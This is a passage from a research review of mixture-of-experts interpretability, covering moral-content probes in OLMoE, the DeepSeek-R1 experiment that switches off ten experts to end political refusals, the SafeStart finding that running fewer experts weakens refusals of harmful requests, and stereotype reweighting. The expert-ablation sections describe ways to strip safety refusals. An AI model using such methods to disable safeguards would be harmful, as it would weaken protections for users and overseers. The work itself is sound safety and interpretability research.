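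Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on 11 versions of the model saved during training. The earliest had trained on 20 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the eventual total, and its experts already averaged 92.1% at the peak layer. The average stayed between 92% and 94% for the rest of training. The five highest-scoring experts kept changing, and successive versions never shared more than two of them. Two random lists of five would share 0.4 experts on average, so a maximum overlap of two across ten comparisons is unremarkable.

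### What the experts received

The moral content was already in the experts' input, so these scores may not reflect anything the experts added. Probes on OLMoE's whole hidden state scored 99% to 100%, and moral content was readable from the first layer on. Probes on the typical expert's output scored slightly lower, at 93%.

An expert can pass on moral information from its input without doing any processing specific to morality. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for moral sentences and −1 for neutral ones. If an expert only doubled every number and rearranged them, a probe could still identify every moral sentence from its output.

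The natural control is to keep the trained hidden state, replace the expert with a network of the same shape but random weights, and train a probe on its output. An OLMoE expert first mixes its 2,048 inputs into 1,024 intermediate values. Random mixing on that scale usually keeps sentences distinguishable if their hidden states were already well separated, so a probe on the random expert could plausibly score almost as high as probes on the real ones. If it scored 90%, the experts' own training would account for only about three points of the 93% at layer 14.

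Reblitz-Richardson did not run this control. The 11 training checkpoints can't replace it, because even the earliest combines trained experts with a trained hidden state. In an earlier paper on the same 240 pairs, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that probes on a completely untrained dense model, OLMo-2 1B, averaged only 58.6% accuracy. So some part of the network has to be trained, but that part could be entirely upstream of the experts.

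The experts also received input that they would never get in normal use. Every expert ran on every sentence, with the sentence's tokens averaged into a single input, whereas the router would have sent it only certain individual tokens. Because experts are nonlinear, an expert's output for the averaged input differs from the average of its outputs for the individual tokens.

The moral probe on every expert in OLMoE's last layer scored at least 82%, including the probe on the expert that Herbst and colleagues identified as closing brackets in LaTeX formulas. That score is not a good reason to think the bracket expert has a role in moral judgment. The uniform scores also don't refute the label of the OLMoE expert that supposedly deals with morality and religion, because that label depends on where the expert contributes most, which the probes don't measure.

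Vocabulary also accounts for a good part of the signal. In the earlier paper, Reblitz-Richardson gave the pairs to a classifier that uses only the words in a sentence, not their order, and it reached 86%. The experts in OLMoE's first four layers averaged less than that, while those in layer 14 beat it by about seven points.

A harder test uses sentences whose moral content depends on how words combine. "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" describes a different act if "humiliate" replaces "protect", though neither word alone determines the moral content. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three of the four types of such sentences and tested them on the fourth. In the dense OLMo-2 1B, the probes averaged 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for the word classifier. So a small dense model does represent some moral content in context. The probes on OLMoE's experts used only the easier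 pairs, so they can't show whether any expert helps distinguish lying to protect someone from lying to humiliate them.

### What a Gini coefficient of 0.02 means

Reblitz-Richardson summarized the evenness of the scores with a Gini coefficient, which did not exceed 0.023 in any layer of the finished model. The coefficient can range from 0 to 1 in general, but its range is much narrower for these accuracies because an expert with no moral information still scores about 50%.

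The coefficient is the average difference between two randomly drawn experts, divided by twice the mean. Suppose a share p of the experts score 100% and the rest score 50%. Then:

G = p(1 − p) / (1 + p)

This is largest when p is about 0.41, where it equals 0.17. No set of accuracies between 50% and 100% can exceed that.

| Scores of 64 experts | Gini of accuracy | Gini of accuracy above 50% |
|---|---|---|
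| All equal | 0 | 0 |
| One at 100%, the rest at 50% | 0.015 | 0.98 |
| Five at 100%, the rest at 50% | 0.067 | 0.92 |
| 27 at 100%, the rest at 50% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Actual scores in layer 14 | 0.017 | 0.04 |

A layer with a single perfect moral expert and 63 useless ones would have a coefficient of 0.015, lower than the 0.017 that Reblitz-Richardson measured in layer 14. Even the most extreme specialization possible would therefore have looked like no specialization. Strong specialization, with two to five good experts and the others near chance, would give a value between 0.03 and 0.07, not above 0.20 as Reblitz-Richardson suggests.

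The scores are even, though. After subtracting the 50% that guessing would earn, the Gini coefficient is about 0.04 in layer 14, compared with 0.98 for the layer with one moral expert. The lowest score, 84.4%, shows this more simply, so the Gini coefficient adds nothing to the case. Readers can check the claim using the minimum and the average.

### How much the router's preference matters

Experts with similar probe scores might still differ in importance if the router sent moral sentences to some of them more than others. Reblitz-Richardson therefore compared how the router handled the moral and neutral sentences. The largest difference for any expert in any layer was 1.8%, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that moral content has almost no effect on routing.

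Whether 1.8% is small depends on what it is a percentage of. The router divides a total probability of 100% among 64 experts, so the average expert gets about 1.56%. If the preference is in percentage points, an average expert would go from 1.56% on neutral sentences to 3.36% on moral ones, more than doubling its share. If the preference is relative, the same expert would go from 1.56% to 1.59%, which is a negligible change.

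Reblitz-Richardson defines the preference as a difference between average router scores before the softmax. These scores are not naturally expressed as percentages, but if 1.8% means a difference of 0.018, it would multiply an expert's probability by e^0.018, or about 1.018. This interpretation is probably the right one, and it is practically the same as the relative reading.

A second figure supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Expert selection frequencies differed by less than 0.5% between the two kinds of sentence. An average expert in OLMoE processes 12.5% of tokens, so half a percentage point would be a relative change of 4%. But if the frequencies are shares of all selections, the average is again 1.6%, and half a point is nearly a third of that.

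Averaging over tokens could also hide a preference. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words, and an expert that responds to "betrayed" need not run on "the". If a sentence has 12 tokens and the router's scores change at only one of them, an average difference of 0.018 corresponds to a difference of 0.22 at that token, enough to raise the expert's probability there by about a quarter. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that averaging may mask effects at single tokens.

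These results are compatible with *OLMoE*, in which Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), who built the model, report that its experts specialize by domain and vocabulary. The sentences in each pair share a topic, and a router can send legal text and recipes to different experts while barely distinguishing a moral sentence from a neutral one about the same office.

### Fragility and "output dilution"

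Reblitz-Richardson found that moral content was about as readable in OLMoE as in the dense model OLMo-2 1B, but much easier to obscure with noise in OLMoE. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI. They have the same number of layers and vectors of the same length, and OLMo-2 1B has about as many parameters as OLMoE uses for each token, but the models differ in their training data and in how long they trained.

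Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on the clean hidden states, added random noise to the test data in steps, and recorded the noise level at which accuracy fell below 60%. The dense model tolerated 4.2 times as much noise as OLMoE. Within OLMoE, the router's choices were robust, but the combined output of the experts was by far the most fragile component.

The proposed explanation is "output dilution". The layer adds up only a few experts' outputs, each reduced by its router weight, so its output should be much smaller than that of a dense feed-forward network, and less noise should be enough to swamp it. Reblitz-Richardson found that the feed-forward output varied across texts 74 times as much, on average, in the dense model as in the mixture-of-experts model. The ratio ranged from 5 in layer 2 to 167 in layer 0.

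OLMoE's design must cause some dilution. Muennighoff and colleagues report that the model does not rescale the probabilities of the eight chosen experts to sum to one. If the router gave all 64 experts the same probability, each weight would be 1/64. Eight outputs of equal length pointing in unrelated directions would then add up to a vector √8/64 times as long as one of them, which is a reduction by a factor of about 23. A router with stronger preferences would give the chosen experts more weight and reduce the output less, so the weighting probably explains only part of the factor of 74.

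The measurement itself may explain much of the rest. OLMo-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the residual stream, as Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, describe:

x′ = u + RMSNorm(FeedForward(u))

RMSNorm divides a vector by the typical size of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If the dense network's raw output shrank by a factor of 74, the vector that reaches the residual stream would barely change. Reblitz-Richardson recorded the output before this step. The figure of 74 therefore compares what OLMoE's experts add with a quantity that the dense model rescales before using, so it does not measure how much more the dense network contributes.

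The noise test has a similar problem. Suppose moral and neutral sentences are 2 units apart in a model whose activations have a typical size of 1, and 0.2 units apart in a model whose activations have a typical size of 0.1. Noise of size 1 would obscure the difference far more in the second model, even though the distance between the sentences is twice the typical activation size in both.

Reblitz-Richardson's follow-up, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), corrected for this and used separate probes for the six moral foundations. For these probes, the dense model tolerated about 2.3 times as much noise as OLMoE before the correction, but only about 1.2 times as much when the noise was proportional to the size of each layer's activations. In the corrected test, the dense model reached the highest noise level tried, so the true gap could be larger. Still, most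 of the original difference seems to come from the scale of the activations rather than a weaker representation of morality.

This weakens one of the practical worries in the OLMoE study. Reblitz-Richardson predicted that fine-tuning would disturb moral content more easily in MoE models, because a small change to the weights could be large relative to the experts' output. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the noise test provides little evidence for it.

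### From readable content to behaviour

The probes measured moral content but none of the other properties an auditor might want to find. Sheltering a stranger and betraying a friend both count as moral in these pairs, so a probe can separate them from neutral sentences without distinguishing right from wrong, even though Reblitz-Richardson sometimes calls the property moral valence. The probes have even less to do with political stance, since none of the pairs contrast two sides of a political question.

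The same material could have addressed a more political question, whether any expert responds mainly to particular moral foundations. The weight people give to care and fairness relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity predicts their political orientation, so an expert that responded mainly to loyalty would be interesting. But each expert's probe pooled all six foundations, and the test set has only eight pairs for each foundation, too few to compare 64 experts reliably. The follow-up separates the foundations, but only in the hidden state of whole layers. There, Reblitz-Richardson found that the six corresponding directions in OLMoE are distinct but overlap somewhat, much as they do in the dense model.

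OLMoE-1B-7B is also a small base model, not trained to follow instructions or decline requests. It generated no answers in the experiment, so there was no response policy to study. Larger models may distribute moral content differently. Herbst and colleagues found that the advantage of MoE models over dense ones in their neuron probes grows as the router uses a smaller fraction of the experts. That fraction is a quarter as large in DeepSeek-V3 as in OLMoE.

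Even a perfect probe on a large chat model would not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. In an earlier experiment on a dense model, Reblitz-Richardson used training to suppress, by about three standard deviations, a direction that a probe had found for persona traits. Ratings of the model's behaviour changed by no more than 0.01 on a ten-point scale, presumably because the model held the same information in other directions.

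Refusals give a second example. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that probes could identify moral content in the dense OLMo-3 7B with 100% accuracy, but about three-quarters of what drove the model's refusals lay outside its moral representations. An auditor who ranked components by how well a probe could read morality from them would have missed most of what drove the refusals.

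## Switching off experts linked to political refusals in DeepSeek-R1

Switching experts off tests dependence more directly than probing does. In *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025) tried it on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that refuses many questions about Chinese politics. When they switched off ten of its 14,848 routed experts, R1 stopped refusing about half of the sensitive prompts it had refused before. This is the most direct evidence so far that a political behaviour depends on particular experts. It is fairly good evidence that the ten experts contribute to R1's refusals, but it doesn't show whether they are involved in refusing itself or simply respond to the topic of China.

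### Finding the ten experts

R1 has the same layout of experts as DeepSeek-V3. Dahlke and colleagues at the German company TNG Technology Consulting gave R1 756 questions of the form "What happened {time} {place}?" The times were years from 1980 to 2025 and phrases such as "yesterday" and "last month". The places included Beijing, Shanghai, Singapore, Paris, Heathrow and the Berlin Wall.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these questions, it replied in one of three ways:

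- A refusal skips the reasoning and consists of a fixed apology, which begins "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."
- A stock answer also skips the reasoning, but gives general facts about the place. The researchers call these answers "aligned" because R1 seems to have learned them in a late stage of its training.
- A reasoned answer follows the usual reasoning.

When asked what happened at the Berlin Wall, R1 refused to answer if the question was about yesterday, gave a stock answer if it was about 2023, and reasoned through the question if it was about 2000.

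To find experts linked to refusals, the researchers counted how many times the router selected each expert over the tokens of a question. They scored each expert by taking its average count over the refused questions and subtracting its average over the answered ones. An expert selected four times on average for refused questions and once for answered ones would score 3. Only a few experts stood out, and the researchers chose the top ten, or 0.07% of the total. They counted only over the question, before R1 had written anything, so an expert could not score highly just by processing the wording of the refusal.

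### What changed

The researchers then removed the output of these ten experts and asked the questions again. They did not let other experts replace the ten, so replacements can't have caused the changes. They also tried the reverse, forcing the ten experts to run on every token.

| Intervention | Prompts | Refusals that ended | Other replies that became refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten selected experts off | 756 template questions | about 40% | none |
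| Ten random experts off | 756 template questions | about 9% | about 1% |
| Ten selected experts off | 1,360 sensitive prompts | 52% | about 1.3% |
| Ten selected experts forced on | 756 template questions | about 3% | about 10% of stock answers, 3.6% of reasoned answers |

Forcing the ten experts on had the opposite effect, as one would expect if they promote refusals, but a much weaker one. R1 still answered about nine in ten of the questions that had drawn stock answers, so forcing these experts on is not enough to make it refuse. The researchers report no test with random experts forced on, so it is unclear how much of this small effect is specific to the ten.

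Forcing the experts on also changed 17% of the reasoned answers, mostly into stock answers. Switching them off could do the reverse, as when the stock answer about the Berlin Wall in 2023 became a reasoned one. The experts may influence whether R1 skips its reasoning as well as whether it refuses. The selection method would not have separated experts linked to refusing from experts linked to skipping the reasoning, because every refusal skips the reasoning and only some of the other replies do.

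About 60% of the refusals to template questions remained, as did 48% of those to the sensitive prompts. These results are borderline evidence at best that refusals are localized. Dahlke and colleagues conclude only that such behaviour is "at least partially" encoded in small subsets of experts. They don't report how the effect grows with the number of experts switched off, which would help explain the remaining refusals. If switching off ten more experts ended nearly as many refusals as the first ten did, the behaviour would be spread over many experts. If it ended hardly any, the rest of the behaviour would probably lie in attention or in the shared experts, whose role routing counts can't reveal.

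### Refusal or China?

The questions that R1 refused were mostly about China. When Dahlke and colleagues mapped the questions by their patterns of expert activity, the most distinct cluster of refusals concerned Chinese places and events. R1 reasoned about most events of the 1980s and 1990s, but refused questions about events in Beijing or Shanghai. The difference in expert activity between refused and answered questions therefore largely reflects whether a question is about China.

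The template makes this problem worse. Every question begins with "What happened", and a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so the router sends those two words to the same experts in all 756 questions. Any difference in the counts must come from the time, the place and the few tokens after them. An expert that helps R1 recall facts about Chinese cities would run often on "Beijing" and "Shanghai", and could easily rank in the top ten.

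Switching off an expert that responds to the topic of China might end refusals. If R1 represented less clearly that a question was about Beijing, later layers would be less likely to produce a refusal. R1's refusals would then depend on the expert, but an auditor would be wrong to label it a refusal expert, and removing it might also make R1's answers about China less accurate.

The researchers checked whether switching off the experts damaged the model, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding. The coding score rose from 7.44 to 8.56 out of 10 with the experts off, and no other reported score moved by more than 0.31. Each area has only about ten tasks, so one or two failures could account for the change in coding. These scores make general damage unlikely, but MT-Bench does not test knowledge about China.

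#### How far the new prompts help

The effect carried over to the 1,360 sensitive prompts, which is the strongest evidence that the experts track refusal. These prompts share no template, and many concern subjects other than events in Beijing or Shanghai, such as Taiwanese independence and Xi Jinping. The ten experts are therefore unlikely to respond only to the template's wording or to the names of the two cities.

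The result does not rule out an effect of China as a topic, because the new prompts that R1 censors are again the ones more clearly about China. Ian Webster, co-founder of the software company Promptfoo, which published the prompts, explains in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* that they cover topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, with about 20 prompts per topic. R1 censored about 85% of them, and the rest were "generally not China-specific enough". Dahlke and colleagues say that the result validates their experts as corresponding to "the general concept of answer refusal", which is more than these prompts can show.

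Many of the prompts are also harmful requests that happen to be about China. OpenAI has no reason to make its models follow Chinese policy, yet its o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of the 1,156 prompts that R1 had censored (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025, *R1dacted*). Some of the refusals that ended when the experts were switched off may therefore have been ordinary safety refusals. The 52% figure mixes the two kinds, so it can't show that the experts are specific to political refusals either.

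One result points the other way. With the ten experts off, R1 stopped refusing a question about what happened at the Berlin Wall yesterday. An expert that handles China should have little to do with that question, though one that handles political upheaval under communist governments might. The researchers could have investigated this by comparing the Berlin Wall questions R1 refused with those it answered, since they all concern the same place.

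#### Comparisons that would separate the two

There are several ways to compare R1's refusals with its answers on the same topic. Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarize or translate 1,965 articles that had been censored on the Chinese internet, and saw no censorship. R1 seems to react to direct questions about these subjects, not to every text that mentions them. If the ten experts ran as often when R1 translated an article about Tiananmen Square as when it refused to answer a question about the same subject, they would probably be tracking the topic.

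Another comparison could use questions on a single subject. Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the categories, but only 20 of the 30 about the Great Leap Forward and 23 of those about the Dalai Lama. If some experts ran more on the 20 censored questions about the Great Leap Forward than on the ten that R1 answered, the subject of China could not explain the difference. Thirty questions are too few to search nearly 15,000 experts, so it would be better to test only the ten experts already chosen.

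DeepSeek-V3 would make a third comparison, because DeepSeek trained it and R1 from the same base model, so their sets of experts match, but V3 censors far less. Naseh and colleagues found that, of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, V3 gave a canned pro-government answer to 12.92% and refused 0.48%. If the ten experts were just as active in V3 on questions it answers, their activity alone could hardly be a sign of refusal.

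### Were the random experts a fair comparison?

Switching off ten random experts ended about 9% of the refusals, 31 percentage points less than switching off the selected ten. This suggests that the difference comes from something particular to the selected ten, but the random experts were not matched for how often they run, which could account for part of it.

The researchers selected these experts because they run often on refused questions. If each ran on half of the tokens, switching off all ten would remove five expert outputs per token. Ten experts with an even load would each run on 3.1% of the tokens, so switching them off would remove only 0.3 outputs per token, a sixteenth as many. The blog version of *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025) reports that on one question about the Berlin Wall, some 10 to 20 experts were very active while others did not run at all, so some of the ten randomly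 chosen experts may have had no output to remove.

A fairer control would use experts that run on the refused questions as often as the selected ten do, but run just as often on the answered ones. It would also need many such sets. The researchers describe only one random set, which can't show how much the effect varies between sets.

The results also suggest that R1's refusals are easy to disturb. In a second experiment, Dahlke and colleagues used the same method, with simple sums as prompts, to find ten experts linked to reasoning in English. Switching those off made R1 reason in Chinese on 43 of 400 prompts, while switching off ten unrelated experts had that effect on only one. So switching off experts with no known link to the behaviour changed 9% of refusals but only 0.25% of reasoning languages.

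Running fewer experts for each token, a common way to save computation, can also weaken refusals in other models. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied nine MoE models that ran only about two-thirds of their usual experts for each token. On harmful requests that came with an instruction not to refuse, three of the models complied significantly more often, although their scores on general knowledge fell by less than two points. The largest increase in compliance was 18.4 percentage points, in Qwen1.5-MoE. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3, became safer.

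That intervention removes far more than ten experts out of the 464 that R1 runs for each token, so it doesn't explain away the 40%. But it shows that a model can lose refusals for reasons unrelated to any refusal expert while keeping its general abilities. The selected experts probably do have a specific effect, since 40% is far from 9%, but a matched control could shrink the gap considerably.

### What takes the place of a refusal

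R1 can stop refusing without answering the question. Asked about events at the Berlin Wall yesterday, R1 with the ten experts off replied that the wall fell on November 9, 1989, which is true but doesn't answer the question. Dahlke and colleagues count this as an ended refusal because their three classes depend on whether R1 apologizes and whether it reasons, not on what the answer claims.

A reply that repeats an official political line would also pass this test. When Webster gave R1 a prompt about pro-independence broadcasts in Taipei, it replied without any reasoning that Taiwan "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times". Webster counts this as censorship. Dahlke and colleagues would presumably classify the reply as a stock answer, and a change from an apology to this statement would count as a success.

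R1 mostly censors political questions by giving canned pro-government answers. Naseh and colleagues collected prompts from social media and from GPT-4o, and removed any that one of three other models flagged as harmful. This left 10,030 questions that R1 censors and the other models do not. R1 gave a canned pro-government answer to 97.3% of them and explicitly refused only 2.7%, or about 270. Replacing every refusal with a frank answer would therefore leave more than 97% of the censored replies unchanged.

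R1 still censored 99.57% of the prompts after they were translated into Chinese, but only 0.02% of the censored replies were explicit refusals. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore miss nearly all of R1's censorship of these prompts in Chinese.

Official answers may also be harder to locate than refusals. Naseh and colleagues trained a small dense model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus ten censored replies about Taiwan. The model then censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan when the ten replies were canned political answers, and 98.5% when they were all the same apology. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to memorize. If so, a few experts could account for much of R1's apology but not for its varied statements about Taiwan, Xinjiang or the Party.

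A reasoned answer can also be incomplete. For the 99 most frequently censored topics, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counts relevant keywords in R1's reasoning and in its final answer, and finds significantly more in the reasoning in nearly all cases. It concludes that censorship is "not only operational at the refusal level". The measure is rough, since the reasoning may contain more keywords just because it is longer. Still, a reply that moves from the refused class to the reasoned class may leave out what the user wanted to know. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that in the dense model Qwen3-8B, removing a direction linked to political refusals ended them but left the model giving wrong answers.

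The R1 experiment is therefore evidence about response policy, not stance. To study stance, researchers would have to switch off the experts on questions that R1 already answers and check whether its answers take a different side.

### Refusals of harmful requests

Research on harmful requests gives mixed evidence on how concentrated refusals are. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, compared expert use on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts in Mixtral 8x7B, which has 256 experts. Selection counts showed no clear difference between the two groups of prompts for 216 experts. A second measure, based on how strongly the router's weights for an expert affect the model's predictions, showed no clear difference for 245.

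Siddiky then switched off five experts chosen by each measure and tested the model on 100 harmful requests. The number of requests the model refused or otherwise didn't help with fell from 24 to 14 with the first five off, and from 34 to 22 with the second five off. Siddiky concludes that no single small, fixed set of experts controls refusals in Mixtral.

The net reductions are 42% and 35%, close to the 40% in R1, although Dahlke and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their results. In both studies, a few experts affect a substantial minority of refusals and most refusals remain, so the studies disagree more about how to describe the data than about the data itself. However, the experts are not directly comparable. Five experts are 2% of Mixtral's total, and each processes about a quarter of all tokens, so they probably do many things besides refusing.

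The Mixtral results are also uncertain. The model refused 24 requests in one unmodified run and 34 in the other, a difference as large as the first intervention's effect. That intervention ended 18 refusals and produced eight new ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The second intervention's result, with 15 refusals ended and three new, is harder to attribute to chance, but Siddiky did not switch off random experts for comparison.

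More generally, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that experts identified by routing counts were poor predictors of where refusal arises in two of three models. They suggest that these experts may detect harmful content without producing the refusal.

### A later test on Qwen models

Nobody appears to have repeated the R1 experiment on a later DeepSeek model or on a Qwen model. Qwen models may have few political refusals to remove. Naseh and colleagues gave their 10,030 prompts to QwQ-32B, a dense reasoning model from Alibaba, and found only 13 clear refusals. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that the dense Qwen3-8B refuses questions about Tiananmen but mostly gives steered, factual or evasive answers on other sensitive topics.

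The most similar later test studies a different behaviour, declining to give a personal opinion. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked four MoE models which answers they would personally choose to 1,500 questions from international opinion surveys. It used the router's scores to find experts associated with declining, then raised or lowered the router's preference for those experts. The share of political questions on which the model took no position rose from 20.2% to 84.3% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and from 31.8% to 75.4% on average across the four models. The adjusted models usually said that they had no personal opinion, then gave neutral information.

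te Lintelo and colleagues avoided the main weakness of the R1 experiment by comparing political questions on which a model took a position with political questions on which the same model did not, so the political topic alone could not separate the two groups. However, they also added refused harmful requests to one group and ordinary answered questions to the other, so the experts they found may be linked to declining in general. The share of harmless non-political questions that Qwen3 declined did rise by 4.3 percentage points, and its average score on three general benchmarks fell by 4.0 points.

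Te Lintelo and colleagues also used better controls. In two of the models, they applied the same adjustments to randomly placed experts, and the share of questions without a position stayed about the same. They also shuffled the adjustments among the experts within each layer, which keeps each adjustment in its original layer but changes which experts receive them.

| Share of political questions with no position taken | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Phi-3.5-MoE |
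|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 20.2% | 34.3% |
| Selected experts adjusted | 84.3% | 78.1% |
| Same adjustments, random experts | 19.4% | 33.8% |
| Same adjustments, shuffled within layers | 27.6% | 58.9% |

In Qwen3, the shuffled version kept only about 12% of the effect, so the choice of experts within a layer mattered a great deal. In Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model that runs only two experts per token, it kept 56%, so more than half of the effect came from intervening in the right layers, regardless of which experts were adjusted.

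## Reweighting experts to change stereotypes and faithfulness

Changing how strongly the router favours certain experts made Qwen3 far less likely to take political positions, but the same approach has done almost nothing to reduce stereotypes. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*, tried it on five MoE models with 8 to 128 experts per layer. They first reported that OLMoE became noticeably less likely to prefer stereotypes. The effect nearly disappeared in a revised version, published in October 2026 with a third author, Jang.

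Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, had more success with other behaviours. Their method, SteerMoE, promotes some experts and suppresses others. They report that it raised faithfulness to a document the user supplies by up to 27 percentage points, and safety by up to 20. Both teams tested the same versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference in results.

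### Scoring experts by their response to a word

Lee and Choi began with sentence openings such as "The doctor said that", and inserted descriptors to make versions such as "The female doctor said that". They then compared how often the router selected each expert on the two kinds of text. For an expert e and a group g, their main measure is:

difference = |P(e | g) − P(e)|

P(e) is the share of tokens in the neutral openings for which the router selects expert e, and P(e | g) is the same share in openings that mention group g. If an expert runs on 12% of the tokens in neutral openings and 17% of the tokens in openings about women, the difference is 0.05. An expert that drops from 12% to 7% gets the same score, because the score doesn't depend on the direction of the change.

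A second measure, pointwise mutual information, picks up experts that seldom run but run mostly with one group. A third measures how far the routing of the whole layer shifts. The score of each expert, φ, is a weighted sum of the three after rescaling within the layer:

φ = 1.0 × difference + 0.5 × layer shift + 0.3 × mutual information

The layer shift is the same for every expert in a layer, so rescaling removes it, as the revised version notes. In practice, φ depends only on the other two.

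Some of what φ measures has little to do with social groups. The demographic openings are 1.2 to 1.7 tokens longer on average than the neutral ones, and no pair has the same length. A fifth of the demographic openings use a template, "The [descriptor] individual decided to", that has no neutral counterpart. An expert that responds to "individual" or "decided" could therefore get a high score without responding to "female".

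The ranking is also unstable below the top experts. Lee, Jang and Choi found that changing how experts with zero counts are handled almost completely reordered the full list in Qwen3, with a rank correlation of 0.05, though at least five of the eight highest-scoring experts in every layer stayed the same.

The study provides no evidence about political ideology, although the researchers meant to include it. Their 41 descriptors cover nine kinds of group, and four of the descriptors are political: conservative, liberal, moderate and progressive. Combined with 16 professions and five templates, these four make 320 prompts. But the researchers recorded routing only for the first 2,000 of their 3,856 prompts, in file order. Those 2,000 cover gender, race, religion and most of nationality, so no political prompt contributed to any expert's score.

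### Choosing layers and lowering the weights

FARE, as the researchers call their method, lowers the router's scores for experts with a high φ. If z is the list of router scores for a token, the new probabilities are:

p′ = softmax(z − λφ)

λ sets the strength of the intervention. In the layer from the first section, four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the top two run. If expert 2 has a φ of 1.2 and the others have 0, setting λ = 0.5 lowers expert 2's score to 0.4. It still runs, but its weight drops from 0.27 to 0.17. With λ = 1, its score falls to −0.2, and expert 3 replaces it with a weight of 0.12.

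The penalty is the same for every token, so an expert that responds to "female" loses as much of its score on the word "oven" in a recipe as in a sentence about a female doctor. Shared experts, which two of the five models have, keep running as before.

To choose the layers, Lee and Choi applied the penalty to one layer at a time and divided the reduction in stereotype preference by the increase in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Lee and Choi kept the one to three layers with the best ratios in each model, then chose the λ that brought the stereotype score closest to parity.

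In the revised version's single-layer trials, penalizing the high-scoring experts moved the score away from parity in 96 of the 147 layers across the five models. If those experts produced stereotypes, the penalty should have moved the score toward parity in most layers.

### The effect on stereotype preference

The researchers measured stereotypes with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher probability, so a model with no preference would score 50%.

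The intervention changed which experts ran for more than 99% of tokens in OLMoE and Qwen3. The scores hardly moved. These are the results from the revised version, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Before | After | Change in points | Pairs that became less stereotypical | Pairs that became more stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 68.4% (66.0–70.9) | 67.8% (65.4–70.4) | −0.6 | 40 | 31 |
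| Mixtral | 67.0% (64.5–69.4) | 66.5% (63.9–68.8) | −0.5 | 22 | 15 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 65.6% (63.2–68.0) | 64.4% (61.9–66.8) | −1.3 | 37 | 18 |
| Qwen3 | 60.5% (57.9–63.1) | 59.7% (57.3–62.2) | −0.8 | 54 | 42 |

For the fifth model, DeepSeekMoE, the best strength turned out to be zero, which means leaving the model alone.

The intervals in the table describe each score separately. The pairs that flipped give a more precise estimate of the change, with rough 95% intervals of −1.7 to +0.5 points for OLMoE, −2.1 to +0.5 for Qwen3 and −2.2 to −0.3 for Qwen1.5-MoE. OLMoE's score would need to fall by 18 points to reach parity, and the data rule out anything close to that.

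Only the change in Qwen1.5-MoE was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.015). With four models, at least one would show a result that extreme by chance about 6% of the time. In every model, the direction of the change also depended on the strength λ, and some values made the score worse.

Stronger reweighting didn't help either. Lee, Jang and Choi raised λ as far as 6, and OLMoE's score stayed within 0.7 points of the original even as its perplexity rose by about 45%. In separate tests, they blocked the 5 to 30 experts with the highest φ, the 10 to 30 with the lowest, and random sets of 10 or 20. None of these changed the score by more than 1.3 points in any model. An expert's response to demographic words therefore didn't predict whether blocking it would reduce stereotypes.

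The score can move by more than this. Putting an instruction to respond without bias before the sentences raised stereotype preference in all five models, by up to 3.4 points.

The researchers chose the layers and the strength λ using 300 of the 1,508 CrowS-Pairs pairs and then evaluated the result on all of them, so a fifth of the test items had already influenced the settings. On those 300 pairs, the choice of λ changed the result by up to nine pairs, which is 0.6 points on the full set and as large as the whole change in OLMoE. This overlap makes the intervention look slightly better than it is, so it gives no reason to doubt the negative result.

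### Why a larger fall was probably damage

One version of the intervention, the inverted profile, did reduce OLMoE's score substantially, by 6.1 points. It replaces each φ with the highest φ minus that value, which spares the experts that respond most to demographic words and penalizes the rest. Under the theory behind FARE, this should have left stereotypes unchanged or made them worse.

The inverted profile also changed the model far more. It disabled 58 of the layer's 64 experts, leaving six in a layer that normally runs eight for each token. OLMoE's perplexity rose from 29.5 to 53.9.

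A damaged model can look fairer on CrowS-Pairs because a model that chooses between the two sentences at random scores 50%, the same as a model without prejudice. If the damage made a third of OLMoE's choices random and left the others unchanged, its score would fall by 6.1 points, from 68.4% to about 62.3%. Real control over stereotypes would lower the score while leaving the model about as good at predicting ordinary text.

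Damage doesn't always lower the stereotype score, though. Blocking one random set of 20 experts raised OLMoE's perplexity by 38% but left the score unchanged. Perhaps the damage has to be severe, or of a particular kind. It would help to know how far the score falls when random noise raises perplexity by the same factor of 1.8.

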